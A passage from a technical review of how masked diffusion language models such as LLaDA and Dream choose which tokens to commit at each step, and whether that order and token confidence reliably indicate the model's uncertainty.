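EB-Sampler, which Ben-Hamu and colleagues designed, limits how much the tokens committed together could depend on one another. It ranks the masked positions by confidence, margin or entropy, then fills the longest run $U$ from the top of the ranking that satisfies

$$\sum_{i\in U}H_i-\max_{i\in U}H_i\le\gamma ,$$

where $H_i$ is the entropy at position $i$ and $\gamma$ is now a budget in nats. With entropies of 0.02, 0.05, 0.20 and 0.90 and a budget of 0.1, the sampler fills three positions:

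| Number filled | Sum of entropies | Largest | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 1.17 | 0.90 | 0.27 |

The formula leaves out the largest entropy because a token committed alone can't conflict with another token. When the sampler commits two tokens together, the dependence between them can't exceed the entropy of the more predictable one. The difference in the last column generalizes this limit and bounds the joint dependence error, provided the network's distributions are accurate.

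The rule therefore limits possible clashes between tokens rather than doubt about each token. When the ranking is by entropy, the last token in each step can have any entropy. Without the position at 0.20, the sampler in the example would fill the one at 0.90 in its place, since 0.02 and 0.05 still add up to 0.07. That token would be committed one step earlier even though its own distribution had not changed. The entropies of the other tokens in the step must fit within the budget, which is strict. For a choice between two tokens, 0.1 nats corresponds to a split of about 98 to 2. An overseer reading such a trace should not assume that the highest-entropy token in each step has passed a confidence check.

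With a budget of zero, the sampler fills one position per step (more only if some entropies are exactly zero), and with an infinite budget it fills the whole canvas in one step.

He, Liu and colleagues (2026) object in *Reliable Parallel Decoding in Masked Diffusion Language Models* that neither Fast-dLLM nor EB-Sampler checks whether the preceding text that a token depends on is settled. For each candidate token, their sampler adds up the entropies of the positions to its left that would still be masked after the step, and delays the token if the total exceeds an entropy budget. The sampler may therefore commit a token late because the preceding text is uncertain, even when the model is almost certain of the token itself.

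### The number of positions filled per step

A quota fixes the number of forward passes before the model receives the prompt. Under a threshold or an entropy budget, that number depends on the model's predictions, so it can serve as a signal. He et al. ran both kinds of rule on a canvas of 256 positions. Their tests included MATH-500 (a subset of MATH) and two sets of Python programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP.

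| Average forward passes | HumanEval | MBPP | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Either model, default quota | 256 | 256 | 256 | 256 |
| LLaDA, Fast-dLLM | 44 | 45 | 77 | 104 |
| LLaDA, EB-Sampler | 59 | 53 | 89 | 116 |
| Dream, Fast-dLLM | 65 | 58 | 76 | 114 |
| Dream, EB-Sampler | 78 | 62 | 89 | 125 |

Under both rules, both models needed more passes for competition mathematics than for grade-school word problems, as one would expect if the number of passes rose with the model's uncertainty. But the number of passes is a poor guide to difficulty across subjects. With Fast-dLLM, LLaDA used far fewer passes on HumanEval than on GSM8K, yet it solved 43% of the HumanEval problems and 76% of the GSM8K ones. Code may contain many tokens that are easy to predict from syntax alone, whether or not the program works.

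The length of the answer also affects the step count. When Ben-Hamu and colleagues ran Dream on MBPP with a canvas of 512 positions, the average answer filled only about 50. EB-Sampler with a budget of 0.1 used 85 passes to fill the canvas, but only 25 to complete the answer. The remaining passes produced unused text after the answer, so step counts are comparable only if counting stops when the answer is complete.

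Under a quota, the number of tokens filled per step fails the uncertainty check completely. Under a threshold, it passes that check but fails the settings check. In Wu and colleagues' measurements, lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 more than doubled the tokens per step, so two counts are comparable only if the thresholds match.

### Policies trained for speed and reward

Some samplers replace the fixed formula with a small trained network, known as a policy or planner, that chooses which positions to fill. Chen, Ratliff and colleagues (2025), in *dUltra*, added one to LLaDA. It reads the hidden states, which are the vectors that LLaDA computes internally for each position, and gives each masked position a probability $s_i$ of being filled at this step. The sampler then makes an independent random draw for each position, so the chance that it fills exactly the set $U$ is

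$$\prod_{i\in U}s_i\prod_{i\notin U}(1-s_i),$$

with both products taken over the eligible positions.

If the planner gives three positions unmasking probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the sampler has a 1% chance of filling the third but not the first, and a 4.5% chance of filling none. A position whose probability stays at 0.5 has a one in eight chance of still being masked after three steps. Frković and colleagues point out that dUltra's output is therefore random even when the sampler always takes the most likely token. An overseer needs the planner's probabilities as well as the order of commitment to judge whether a delay means anything.

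The meaning of those probabilities depends on how the planner was trained. Chen and colleagues first trained it to imitate Fast-dLLM's choices, so it initially approximated a confidence threshold. They then trained the planner and LLaDA together by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers and text to which a separate autoregressive model assigned high probability, and penalizing each step. They did not include a reward for filling positions in order of confidence.

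The order of commitment can stop reflecting the model's confidence, as happened in one failed version of the planner. Without a correction to the training method, the planner's probabilities all fell towards zero and it stopped filling positions, whatever the model predicted for them. Chen and colleagues suspect that when a run scored below average, the training made all of its choices less likely, including correct commitments. They fixed the problem by training the planner only on runs that scored above average.

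The successful version also changed what confidence means. The table compares the original LLaDA with the version that Chen and colleagues trained for coding.

| Network and rule | GSM8K accuracy | Passes | MBPP accuracy | Passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original, Fast-dLLM | 77.6% | 57 | 37.8% | 50 |
| Retrained, Fast-dLLM | 75.9% | 15 | 20.4% | 12 |
| Retrained, learned planner | 81.5% | 24 | 37.0% | 20 |

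With the Fast-dLLM rule, the retrained network needed about a quarter as many passes as the original. If both runs used the same threshold, many more tokens exceeded it at each step, so the network had become more confident. Its accuracy did not improve, and on MBPP it fell by almost half. After retraining, a commitment above 0.9 was therefore weaker evidence that the token was correct.

The planner recovered the lost accuracy by using more passes than the threshold did. Some of its delays must therefore contain useful information that the retrained network's confidence lacks, though the results don't show what it is.

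The learned order may also not be unusual. *From Interface to Inference* found that the programs dUltra wrote using its planner were highly similar to programs from strict left-to-right decoding on HumanEval and MBPP. However, it compared the finished programs, and different orders can produce the same program.

### Policies trained to imitate an order

Learned policies usually differ in several ways at once, so it is hard to tell what determines their choices. Sakurai, Xu and Yoon (2026), in *What Makes a Good Unmasking Policy?*, kept LLaDA fixed and varied one feature of the policy at a time. They generated reference runs with Fast-dLLM at a threshold of 0.9 and trained small policies to produce the same text in fewer steps.

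One study compared policies using four inputs: confidence, hidden states, confidence with margin, and confidence with hidden states. To reach 98% of the accuracy that LLaDA gets on GSM8K when it fills one position at a time by confidence, the policy using confidence alone needed 52.9 forward passes, and the one using confidence with hidden states needed 42.1. Hidden states alone did much worse than confidence alone, and adding the margin didn't consistently help. At a lower target of 90%, confidence alone did about as well as confidence with hidden states on GSM8K and slightly better on MBPP. Confidence thus seems to provide most of the information these policies need, with hidden states helping mainly when the accuracy target is high.

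They also tested which predictions the policy should learn to treat as safe to commit. Earlier methods labelled a prediction safe if it matched the token in the finished text. Suppose the reference run fills A, then B, then C, and at the start the network already predicts A and C correctly but gets B wrong. Under the old label, A and C can be committed together. The text then has C visible and B masked, a state the reference run never passed through, and the network may now predict something different for B. In their data, 28.7% of the predictions that the old label marked as safe were of this kind.

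Sakurai and colleagues instead accepted a group of commitments only if it led directly to a later state of the reference run. Under this label, C has to wait for B even though the network already predicts C correctly. The policy's score therefore estimates whether the sampler can skip ahead without leaving Fast-dLLM's path. A high score doesn't guarantee any minimum confidence. This method also has a fallback, which fills the highest-scoring position when none passes the policy's own threshold.

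The policy's order also depends on prefix caching, an engineering setting that has little to do with the text. Caching saves time by reusing earlier computations, but this slightly changes the hidden states. It lowered the policy's accuracy by up to about two percentage points, even when the policy filled one position per step. Sakurai and colleagues conclude that caching affected which tokens the policy committed, and suggest the altered hidden states as the likely cause. Confidence-based samplers were much less sensitive to caching.

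Asano and colleagues trained a planner to imitate their oracle order. They had also tried ranking positions by the probability of the correct token alone, instead of its lead over other tokens. This works less well because the sampler always takes the leading token, even when it is wrong. For example, a position where the correct token has probability 0.45 and a wrong token has 0.50 ranks ahead of one where the correct token leads by 0.40 to 0.10, and the sampler then commits the wrong token. On GSM8K, LLaDA scored 63.0% when positions were ranked by probability alone, compared with 84.5% for the oracle order.

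At generation time the planner does not have the correct answer, so it predicts the oracle's ranking from the prompt and the partly masked text. Its order therefore reflects a learned guess about where the network is likely to be right, which is closer to what an overseer wants to know than the order from a policy trained for speed. But training compares positions only within the same partly masked text, so a high score means only that a position should go before the others. The planner would still put some position first if the network were wrong about all of them.

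## How much of the order comes from blocks, temperature and end-of-text tokens?

Blocks alone can make almost any generation look left to right. Suppose a sampler divides 256 positions into blocks of 32 and fills each block in random order. The rank correlation between commitment order and reading order (1 for a perfect match, 0 for no relation) averages 0.98, because the blocks themselves come in order. A left-to-right trace from a sampler with blocks is therefore no evidence about the model unless we measure the order within each block or remove the blocks.

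### Removing the blocks

He and colleagues ran LLaDA with and without blocks, keeping the weights, the prompt and the confidence rule the same. Both runs answered the first question in the GSM8K test set, on a canvas of 256 positions with one commitment per forward pass. With blocks of 32, the order ran cleanly from left to right. Without blocks it was still broadly left to right, but the sampler left gaps in the second half, including whole stretches of arithmetic, and filled them long after the text around them was finished. They conclude that the block schedule enforces the order and the confidence rule does not. That seems a little strong for this one question, since much of the order survived without blocks.

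Their plot of many GSM8K answers supports them better. Without blocks, LLaDA commits both ends of the canvas early and the middle last. The first forward pass already shows why: confidence is high near the prompt, sags in the middle and rises again towards the end of the canvas, in a U shape. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Analysis of Decoding Biases in Masked Diffusion Models*, found the same ends-first order on six datasets, including maths problems, code and Sudoku, and under the confidence, margin and entropy rules alike. An order that looks much the same for a Sudoku grid and a Python function can't owe much to the particular question. (These plots are averages, so they don't establish that each single answer fills inwards from both ends. Some might run forwards and others backwards.)

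Removing the blocks also ruins many of the answers. He and colleagues measured this with a confidence threshold of 0.9:

| Accuracy (%) | Blocks of 32 | No blocks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LLaDA, GSM8K | 76.4 | 54.6 |
| LLaDA, HumanEval | 43.3 | 27.4 |
| Dream, GSM8K | 81.7 | 35.6 |
| Dream, HumanEval | 60.4 | 22.0 |

Blocks impose the same order on every task, whether or not it suits the task. In Huang and colleagues' tests, blocks raised LLaDA's accuracy on GSM8K word problems from 59.1% to 77.9% but lowered it on 4×4 Sudoku from 23.8% to zero. *Cord* (2026) reports a similar split from an experiment that gave a frozen LLaDA some of the correct tokens before it started. Reasoning tasks benefited when those tokens formed a continuous stretch at the beginning, while code benefited when they were scattered.

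Some samplers get a left-to-right order without blocks by building the direction into the score. Huang and colleagues' UNCODE (called PC-Sampler in an earlier version) multiplies the confidence at position $i$ by $e^{-\lambda i}$ and by a weight that favours rare tokens. With their usual $\lambda=0.25$, moving ten places to the right cuts the score by a factor of twelve, so a token with confidence 0.09 outranks an equally rare token ten places further right with confidence 1. The entropy budget in He and colleagues' own sampler counts only the uncertainty to a token's left. Both methods improve accuracy, but the direction of the order they produce comes largely from the formula.

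Blocks also delay the answer tokens, which an overseer is most likely to care about. On MATH-500, Yeom and colleagues found that LLaDA's answer typically became permanent 23% of the way through generation without blocks and 95% with them.

### Dream's order reverses with temperature

Dream has no blocks by default. Its standard sampler ranks positions by entropy, with a temperature of 0.1 and a "top-p" of 0.9, so it keeps only the most likely tokens that together reach 90% of the probability. On the same GSM8K question, He and colleagues saw this sampler fill the canvas roughly from left to right. When they set the temperature to zero and switched off top-p but kept the lowest-entropy rule, the sampler committed the end-of-text tokens first and worked backwards from the right edge, until the only content left was three tokens of a truncated answer.

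Both runs used the same network and had the same first forward pass, but the sampler computed entropy from different distributions. The default run used the distribution after the temperature and top-p adjustments, while the greedy run used the raw one. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a position near the prompt has three candidate words at 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10, while a position at the far end has EOS at 0.99 and one other token at 0.01. A temperature of 0.1 raises every probability to the tenth power and rescales the results.

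| Entropy (nats) | Word near the prompt | EOS at the far end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw distribution | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| After temperature 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.00 |
| After top-p 0.9 as well | 0.00 | 0.00 |

On the raw distribution, EOS ranks well ahead of the leading word. After the adjustments, the word has 0.903 of the probability, top-p discards everything else, and the word ties with EOS at zero entropy. With only two candidate tokens, a split of 0.56 to 0.44 is enough to produce this result. The default settings therefore remove the end tokens' advantage and most of the difference between a near-guess and a certainty.

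Something else must then break the tie between positions. If the software takes the leftmost one, the result is a left-to-right order unrelated to confidence. This would fit the default trace, although one trace can't confirm it. He and colleagues advise computing the ordering score from the same adjusted distribution as the token, which is sensible for getting good answers. An overseer also needs the raw distribution in the log, because the adjusted one can assign zero entropy to a position where the network gave its top tokens nearly equal probability.

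LLaDA's sampler draws the tokens first and then ranks the positions, so temperature changes the order only by changing which tokens are drawn. Jeon, Jeon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Low-Confidence Remasking Traps Flexibility* that researchers use the name "confidence-based decoding" for both this procedure and one that first picks the position with the highest top probability and then draws a token there. The two are identical at temperature zero. At higher temperatures, the second procedure would still choose the same next position for a given canvas, while LLaDA's might not. A trace labelled only "confidence-based, temperature 0.7" could therefore have come from either procedure.

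Their analysis also predicts a pattern that a reader could easily mistake for doubt. Suppose $m$ masked positions all have the same distribution, and a draw produces the most likely token with probability $c$. LLaDA's procedure commits a less likely token only if all $m$ draws miss the top one, which has probability

$$(1-c)^m .$$

With $c=0.6$ and 32 positions left, the sampler almost never has to commit an unlikely token. The chance rises to 6% with three positions left, 16% with two, and 40% with one. In real runs on GSM8K, Jeon and colleagues found that LLaDA almost always committed top-ranked tokens until the end of each sequence or block. Unlikely tokens therefore cluster at the ends of blocks, where the sampler has no better draw to take. Halving the block length makes these clusters twice as frequent.

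### Reading order inside a block

*Decoding in Order-Agnostic Language Models* (Yao, 2026) measured the order of commitment within blocks. LLaDA-2.1-mini continued 1,000 passages of web text, generating 128 tokens in blocks of 32, one token per step. In the first block, excluding EOS tokens, the rank correlation between commitment order and reading order was 89.1% for the confidence rule and 80.7% for the margin rule. Neither rule has a built-in left-to-right preference, so the correlation must come from the model's predictions. For a block of 32 content tokens, 89.1% corresponds to a typical displacement of about four places, and 80.7% to nearly six. In one of Yao's examples, the model advances almost strictly one word at a time, and in another it only occasionally swaps neighbours.

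Yao tested only one checkpoint, of LLaDA-2.1, in which each position can attend to its own block and earlier blocks but not later ones. The correlations don't apply to the original LLaDA when it generates without blocks, since positions at the far end can then be unmasked from the first step.

Yao explains the order by locality. The position just after the prompt is the most closely related to the visible text, so the network predicts it best. Once the sampler fills it, the next position has a visible neighbour and becomes the easiest to predict in turn. On this account, the order runs left to right because the prompt is on the left. If text were visible elsewhere, the sampler should also start filling the positions next to it.

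Huang and colleagues ran roughly that experiment with LLaDA on 100 GSM8K problems. Before decoding began, they placed one trivial token, such as a space, "the" or a full stop, a quarter or three quarters of the way along the canvas. Under the confidence rule, LLaDA then started committing tokens around the inserted one as well as at the two ends, and commitments spread outwards from the inserted token. Of all the evidence on ordering, I find this the hardest to reconcile with the idea that early commitment marks what the model has "worked out", because the inserted token had no bearing on the problem.

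An experiment in *Information-Guided Frontier Decoding* (Fang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) makes the effect of the full stop look odd. The researchers committed a single token in masked diffusion models that also take images, and looked at how the predictions around it changed. The name "Starbucks" lowered the entropy of nearby positions a great deal, "2024" lowered it moderately, and punctuation hardly lowered it at all. In another example, a full stop tended to make the correct neighbouring words less probable. The two results may both be right, since the models and tasks differ. When nearly all positions are still masked and most are about equally uncertain, a very small rise in confidence could also be enough to change the ranking, so a position could be committed first because of a difference too small to be meaningful.

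### The end-of-text cascade

Yao left EOS tokens out of the correlations for a good reason. In one example, the prompt calls for a short answer and the confidence rule fills a block of 32 positions as follows:

1. In steps 1 to 3, the sampler commits three content tokens from left to right.
2. At step 4, it jumps to the last position in the block and commits EOS there, at a confidence of only 0.50.
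3. The positions beside it now have a visible EOS as a neighbour, and the network predicts EOS for them at 0.85 to 0.97. The sampler seals seventeen more positions, from right to left.
4. At step 22, it returns to the middle, where eleven positions are still masked.

The long run of highly confident commitments in this log followed from one commitment at 0.50 confidence. The later predictions are confident because an EOS token is nearly always followed by more EOS tokens, so they add almost no independent evidence about where the text should end. The answer then has to fit into whatever space remains.

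The share of EOS tokens in the generated text also varied with the rule:

| Rule | Left to right | Confidence | Margin | Random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EOS share | 2.4% | 7.9% | 11.9% | 12.4% |

Yao attributes the higher shares under confidence and margin to committing the tail early. But the random rule, which ignores confidence, has the highest share. A simpler explanation for all four numbers is that EOS is a plausible prediction for any late position surrounded by blanks, so any rule that fills in the tail before the text reaches it will produce more EOS. A strict left-to-right sampler writes EOS only after all the preceding tokens are in place.

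Huang and colleagues trace the U shape to the same source. Training texts have markers at fixed places, especially at the end, so the network learns to predict them with high confidence from position alone. The sampler fixes the ends first and then works inwards because of locality. The high confidence at the end of the canvas likewise comes from formatting habits, according to He and colleagues, rather than from a correctly computed answer. On Dream, the early tokens were often EOS, which cut the response short and explains much of the fall in accuracy when decoding without blocks.

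Punctuation and other common tokens are also easy to predict, and Huang and colleagues argue that uncertainty-based samplers favour them too. Such tokens made up 41.7% of LLaDA's selections, against 20.9% for an autoregressive model, Qwen 2.5. This difference mostly indicates that LLaDA's outputs contain more punctuation and filler. It is weak evidence about order because the share stayed near 40% throughout generation, whereas if the sampler committed punctuation early, the share would start well above its average and finish below it. Huang and colleagues' intervention is more persuasive. When the sampler picked a trivial token, they made it choose a non-trivial one instead with some probability, and accuracy on GSM8K rose steadily as that probability increased. Fang and colleagues' alternative sampler, which penalises structural tokens, committed punctuation later than the baseline and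 improved most scores.

### Suppressing the end tokens

LLaDA's released code can suppress the confidence of EOS and a related end-of-turn token so that they don't rank high enough to be committed early. Yeom and colleagues turned this setting off on GSM8K and changed nothing else.

| LLaDA on GSM8K, no blocks | Suppression off | Suppression on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 52.8% | 75.6% |
| Responses with almost nothing before the answer | 90.8% | 3.2% |
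| Typical point at which the answer became permanent | 19% | 47% |
| Typical point for the reasoning | 50% | 27% |
| Answer committed before the reasoning | 77% | 17% |

Changing one setting for two special tokens reversed the order of reasoning and answer. The last three figures in the suppression-off column are based on only 22 responses, because the others had hardly any reasoning to time. Those 22 may be unusual. The collapse in the second row doesn't have this problem. With suppression off, the sampler left almost no room for reasoning in nine out of ten responses.

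The collapse was more common on longer canvases, which have a longer tail to fill with end-of-text tokens, and less common with blocks. Dream is also prone to it. In older runs without suppression, Yeom and colleagues measured 37.6% accuracy with no restriction on position and 78.0% with blocks. Blocks and suppression both keep the sampler away from the tail, so a developer who uses either will see a more orderly trace from the same network.

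### Is the left-to-right order an artifact?

There is a good case that much of the order comes from the decoding settings. Without blocks, LLaDA tends to fill the ends before the middle, and without its default temperature and top-p settings, Dream filled the canvas backwards on the question that He and colleagues traced. Published descriptions of the two models also contradict each other. *Lost in Diffusion* (2026) describes LLaDA as almost left to right, with reversals of one or two tokens, and Dream as more flexible. *MDPO* (2025) found that Dream gave higher confidence to the earlier masked positions, much as an autoregressive model would, while LLaDA favoured both ends. Block settings may explain the contradiction, because the *MDPO* comparison used no blocks, while *Lost in Diffusion* calls LLaDA's generation "chunk-wise", which is how a run with blocks would look. An order reported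 without the settings may therefore reflect those settings rather than a trait of the model.

Blocks don't explain all of the order. They can't explain Yao's correlations, which come from within a single block. In another example, Yeom and colleagues told LLaDA to give only the final answer to 250 GSM8K questions. It committed the same tokens at the same steps with blocks, without them, and with a moving window near the leftmost mask, even though the unrestricted sampler had an average of 256.5 positions to choose from at each step and the block sampler had 16.5. The order didn't depend on the block setting here, but this was an easy test because the responses contained only seven ordinary tokens.

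Some of the left-to-right order may also come from the models' training. Dream's developers started from Qwen 2.5, which had learned to predict the next word from 18 trillion tokens, and then trained it on 580 billion tokens of masked text. *MDPO* suggests that this history is why Dream is more confident about tokens further to the left.

Kim (2026), in *Path-Dependent Denoising*, works out what such a preference would consist of. Let $p$ be the true distribution of a text $X$, $q$ the network's predictions, and $C_m$ the text visible at step $m$ of an order $\pi$ that fills one position at a time. The average loss in that order is

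$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\log q^{\pi}(X)\right]=H(X)+\sum_{m}\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid C_m)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid C_m)\big)\right].$$

The entropy $H(X)$ is the same for every order. The sum adds up the network's errors over the contexts that the order passes through, with KL measuring how far each prediction is from the true distribution. Left to right is therefore the best order for a network that makes smaller errors when given an unbroken opening than when given scattered words. Yao's measurements are consistent with this, since LLaDA-2.1-mini assigned fixed texts the highest probability in left-to-right order. For a perfect network the sum is zero, so order again makes no difference, however sequential language is.

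But a sampler can't measure these errors, so it ranks positions by confidence. Confidence is an unreliable guide to error at the end of the canvas, where LLaDA and Dream are confident but often wrong. The theorem explains why a left-to-right order might give better text, but it doesn't imply that a confidence rule will find that order, and in the runs without blocks it often doesn't.

I think both readings are right, about different parts of the trace. The overall order in which the canvas is filled depends a great deal on blocks, end-of-text suppression and temperature. The order of content tokens within a block does reflect the network's confidence, but that confidence depends heavily on which neighbours are visible. In nearly any text, one would expect to see a word committed just after its left-hand neighbour, so an overseer learns very little about the word from seeing this.

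Departures from reading order should be more informative, provided they aren't noise. *Dependency-Aware Revocable Decoding for Efficient Diffusion Large Language Model Inference* (2026) ranked the remaining masked positions at each step by current confidence and from left to right, then compared both rankings with the order in which one-at-a-time decoding went on to fill them. It did this on LLaDA with GSM8K and on MMaDA, a model that also handles images, with photo captions. One measure was the overlap between the top eight positions in each ranking and the next eight filled. On both models, the confidence ranking matched the later order substantially better. So when a position has higher confidence than one to its left, it tends to keep that lead for several steps, even as new tokens appear around it. After setting aside EOS and punctuation, an overseer could look first at content tokens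 that are filled before a neighbour to their left in the same block.

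## Is token confidence a good measure of the model's uncertainty?

Confidence is the probability of one token at one position, given the text visible at that step. If $v$ is the visible text and $u$ stands for one way of filling the other masked positions, a perfect network's probability for a token at position $i$ would be

$$p(x^i\mid v)=\sum_u p(u\mid v)\,p(x^i\mid u,v).$$

A token's confidence averages over everything that might still fill the other masked positions, so it can't show whether the token depends on them. Suppose a model is completing "The meeting _ in _, _." and gives 0.9 to "is", "Paris" and "France" in the three gaps, and 0.1 to "was", "Rome" and "Italy". The tense doesn't depend on the city, so the confidence in "is" will stay near 0.9 whatever fills the other gaps. The country does depend on the city, so once the city is filled in, the confidence in "France" will move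 to nearly 1 or nearly 0. "Is" and "France" start with the same confidence, although filling in the city first would settle only the country.

The model learns from text to predict which token is likely in a given context, so high token confidence means that the token is the usual one there. It is often the usual one because it is correct, but not always.

### One text, several probabilities

The formula above describes a perfect network. In the drinks example, such a network gave "hot tea" a probability of 0.5 in either order. A real network might also give 0.5 when it fills the first word first. But when it fills the second word first, it might give "tea" 0.8 and then "hot" 0.5, which multiply to 0.4. Each prediction looks sensible alone, but no single distribution over two-word texts is consistent with all of them.

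Yao measured how far LLaDA-2.1-mini departs from this kind of coherence. For the same 1,000 web passages, Yao revealed the 128 tokens that actually came next, one at a time and in several orders, and added up the log-probabilities the model gave them. The average per token ranged from −3.00 (left to right) to −3.49 (always revealing the least probable true token next), which correspond to typical probabilities of 5% and 3% per token. Over 128 tokens, this gap of 0.49 nats per token makes the same text about $10^{27}$ times as probable in the first order as in the second.

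This means the model's predictions can't be treated as if they all came from one joint distribution. The model doesn't assign a single probability to the text, and its confidence in a token depends partly on the order in which it filled in the others. If a token has a confidence of 0.8 in one run and 0.6 in another that used a different order, the order alone may explain the difference. The result also weakens the proof behind confidence thresholds, because the proof assumes a consistent joint distribution.

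The chain rule applies to every order of a fixed text, so the comparison is valid even though the order at the bottom of the range was chosen by using the true text to find low probabilities. But choosing an order this way tends to pick out places where the network underestimates the true token, so 0.49 is probably closer to a worst case than to a typical gap. The order that reveals the most probable true token first, which is the nearest equivalent of the confidence rule, scored almost the same as left to right. The orders also differed only within blocks of 32.

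### Calibration

A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days with a forecast of 70%. Expected calibration error measures how far a model falls short of this. One sorts $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence, compares each bin's average confidence with its share of right answers, and averages the gaps, weighted by the size of the bin:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr| .$$

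Suppose a model gives 100 answers. Sixty have a confidence near 0.95, and 45 of those are right, so their accuracy is 0.75 and the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.20. The other 40 have a confidence near 0.65, and 26 are right, so their gap is zero. The calibration error is the average of the two gaps, weighted by each group's share of the answers, which is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12.

Each token in a written answer has its own confidence, so scoring the whole answer requires combining them. *Bayesian Entropy-Based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models* (Jiang and Park, 2026) takes the geometric mean of the token probabilities at commitment and compares it with whether the whole answer passed the benchmark. Probability theory doesn't require this mean to match the chance that the answer passes. A hundred tokens at 0.95 have a geometric mean of 0.95, but the chance of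 producing exactly that text is 0.6%, and many other texts would also have been right. The calibration error therefore measures how well the geometric mean predicts correctness, and individual token confidences could be better or worse calibrated than it suggests.

The BAYESER method tests how much the predictions depend on the exact weights. It draws ten random variations of the weights in the last few layers, with larger changes in directions that hardly affect the network's predictions. These "posterior samples" approximate the range of weights that are plausible given the training data. BAYESER averages the ten resulting probability distributions at each position, then uses the averages to choose how many positions to fill, which ones (lowest entropy first), and with which tokens. The table compares it with a confidence threshold of 0.9 and with ranking by the entropy of the unaltered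 network's predictions. Countdown is a puzzle in which the model must reach a target number by arithmetic.

| Calibration error × 100 | Dream, threshold | Dream, entropy | Dream, BAYESER | LLaDA, threshold | LLaDA, BAYESER |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4×4 Sudoku | 3.1 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 9.6 | 9.8 |
| GSM8K | 10.0 | 7.1 | 6.5 | 17.5 | 16.7 |
| MBPP | 29.2 | 29.0 | 16.3 | 47.6 | 43.6 |
| HumanEval | 30.9 | 27.3 | 20.2 | 69.1 | 62.8 |
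| MATH-500 | 45.5 | 46.3 | 42.7 | 53.7 | 54.6 |
| Countdown | 66.5 | 60.1 | 25.7 | 53.7 | 54.1 |

The threshold columns mostly reflect how hard the task is. When a model is overconfident in every bin, its calibration error equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, so adding the error to the accuracy gives the average confidence. For Dream, this sum is between 85% and 88% on every task except Sudoku, while accuracy falls from 76% on GSM8K to 19% on Countdown. If Dream was underconfident in some bins, its true average confidence is a little lower. Dream was apparently about as confident on puzzles it usually failed as on word problems it usually solved. LLaDA's raw scores were no better calibrated when the model was used to assign labels. *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers* (2026) reports calibration errors typically between 0.4 and 0.7.

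Averaging over posterior samples helped Dream substantially on code. On MBPP the error fell by almost half, while accuracy fell only from 57.6% to 56.7%. The variations fitted on MBPP also lowered the error on HumanEval without refitting. On GSM8K most of the gain came from ranking by entropy, which needs no averaging. For LLaDA the gains were small, and the error rose slightly on three of the six tasks. Too much variation can make a network fail. With the largest changes Jiang and Park tried, spread over four layers, the model solved none of 128 MBPP problems.

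Averaging several different distributions usually lowers the top probability. If the model is overconfident, this reduces its calibration error even when the new probabilities are no better at separating right answers from wrong ones, which is what an overseer mainly needs them to do.

### Calibrated but uninformative

*Unsure but Certain* (Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran, 2026) measured calibration and separation independently. The researchers gave LLaDA 400 GSM8K questions, first clean and then with typos made by swapping characters, and again took the geometric mean of the tokens' confidences when they were committed.

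| LLaDA on GSM8K | Clean | With typos |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 56.0% | 37.3% |
| Average confidence | 0.988 | 0.982 |
| Calibration error | 0.428 | 0.610 |
| Ranking score (AUROC) | 0.666 | 0.575 |

The ranking score is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. When the questions contained typos, LLaDA's accuracy fell by a third but its confidence barely changed, and its right answers had an average confidence only 0.0022 above its wrong ones. Dream's ranking score was already poor on clean questions, at 0.565, and fell to 0.540 with typos. The ranking scores of two autoregressive models also fell, but on the noisy questions they stayed above those of both diffusion models, at 0.628 for LLaMA 3 8B and 0.612 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

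Yadav and colleagues then rescaled LLaDA's confidences to fit the observed accuracy. The calibration error on noisy questions fell from 0.610 to 0.133, but the ranking score stayed at 0.575 because rescaling didn't change the order of the answers. A detector trained to recognise typos had a lower calibration error, 0.012, but also a lower ranking score, 0.533. Giving every noisy question a confidence of 0.37 would have much the same effect, since the average would be right but readers couldn't tell which answers to trust. BAYESER's lower calibration errors on Dream therefore don't show whether its confidences separate right answers from wrong ones any better.

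Their explanation is that the model treats the damaged question as a coherent problem and solves that problem consistently, so confidence measures how internally consistent the answer is. If a swap changes a number in the question, high confidence in the "wrong" answer may even be reasonable.

Other methods measured the model's uncertainty better than token confidence did. Generating ten more answers and counting how many agreed with the original gave a ranking score of 0.842. A simple classifier applied to the network's hidden states at the answer positions scored 0.665 without extra generation, so the hidden states contained some information about correctness that was missing from the confidence values. However, the classifier needed labelled examples for each task and helped on only five of eleven benchmarks.

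All these results compare whole answers, while a sampler compares positions within one forward pass. If a network inflates every confidence by the same rule, the commitment order stays the same, even if the calibration error is large. Conversely, a good ranking of answers wouldn't prove that the order of positions is meaningful. The survey *Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) suggests computing calibration separately for each masking level, token type and decoding step, which would be more relevant to interpreting a trace.

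### Uncertainty in the surrounding text

The masked-arithmetic experiment by He and colleagues examines uncertainty closer to the level of individual tokens. They took 2,000 correct worked solutions to word problems and hid all the digits of the final answer, along with 4, 8, 16 or 32 digits from the earlier calculations. For each solution and number of hidden digits, they tried 16 different sets of earlier digits to hide. The model then predicted the answer in one forward pass. They measured the uncertainty of the context by summing the entropies at the hidden earlier digits, and compared the five most uncertain sets with the five least uncertain ones for the same solution.

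| Earlier digits hidden | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dream: extra errors with uncertain context (points) | 17.3 | 17.9 | 18.3 | 29.9 |
| Dream: solutions compared | 128 | 322 | 762 | 1,513 |
| LLaDA: extra errors with uncertain context (points) | 28.5 | 24.2 | 24.8 | 28.6 |
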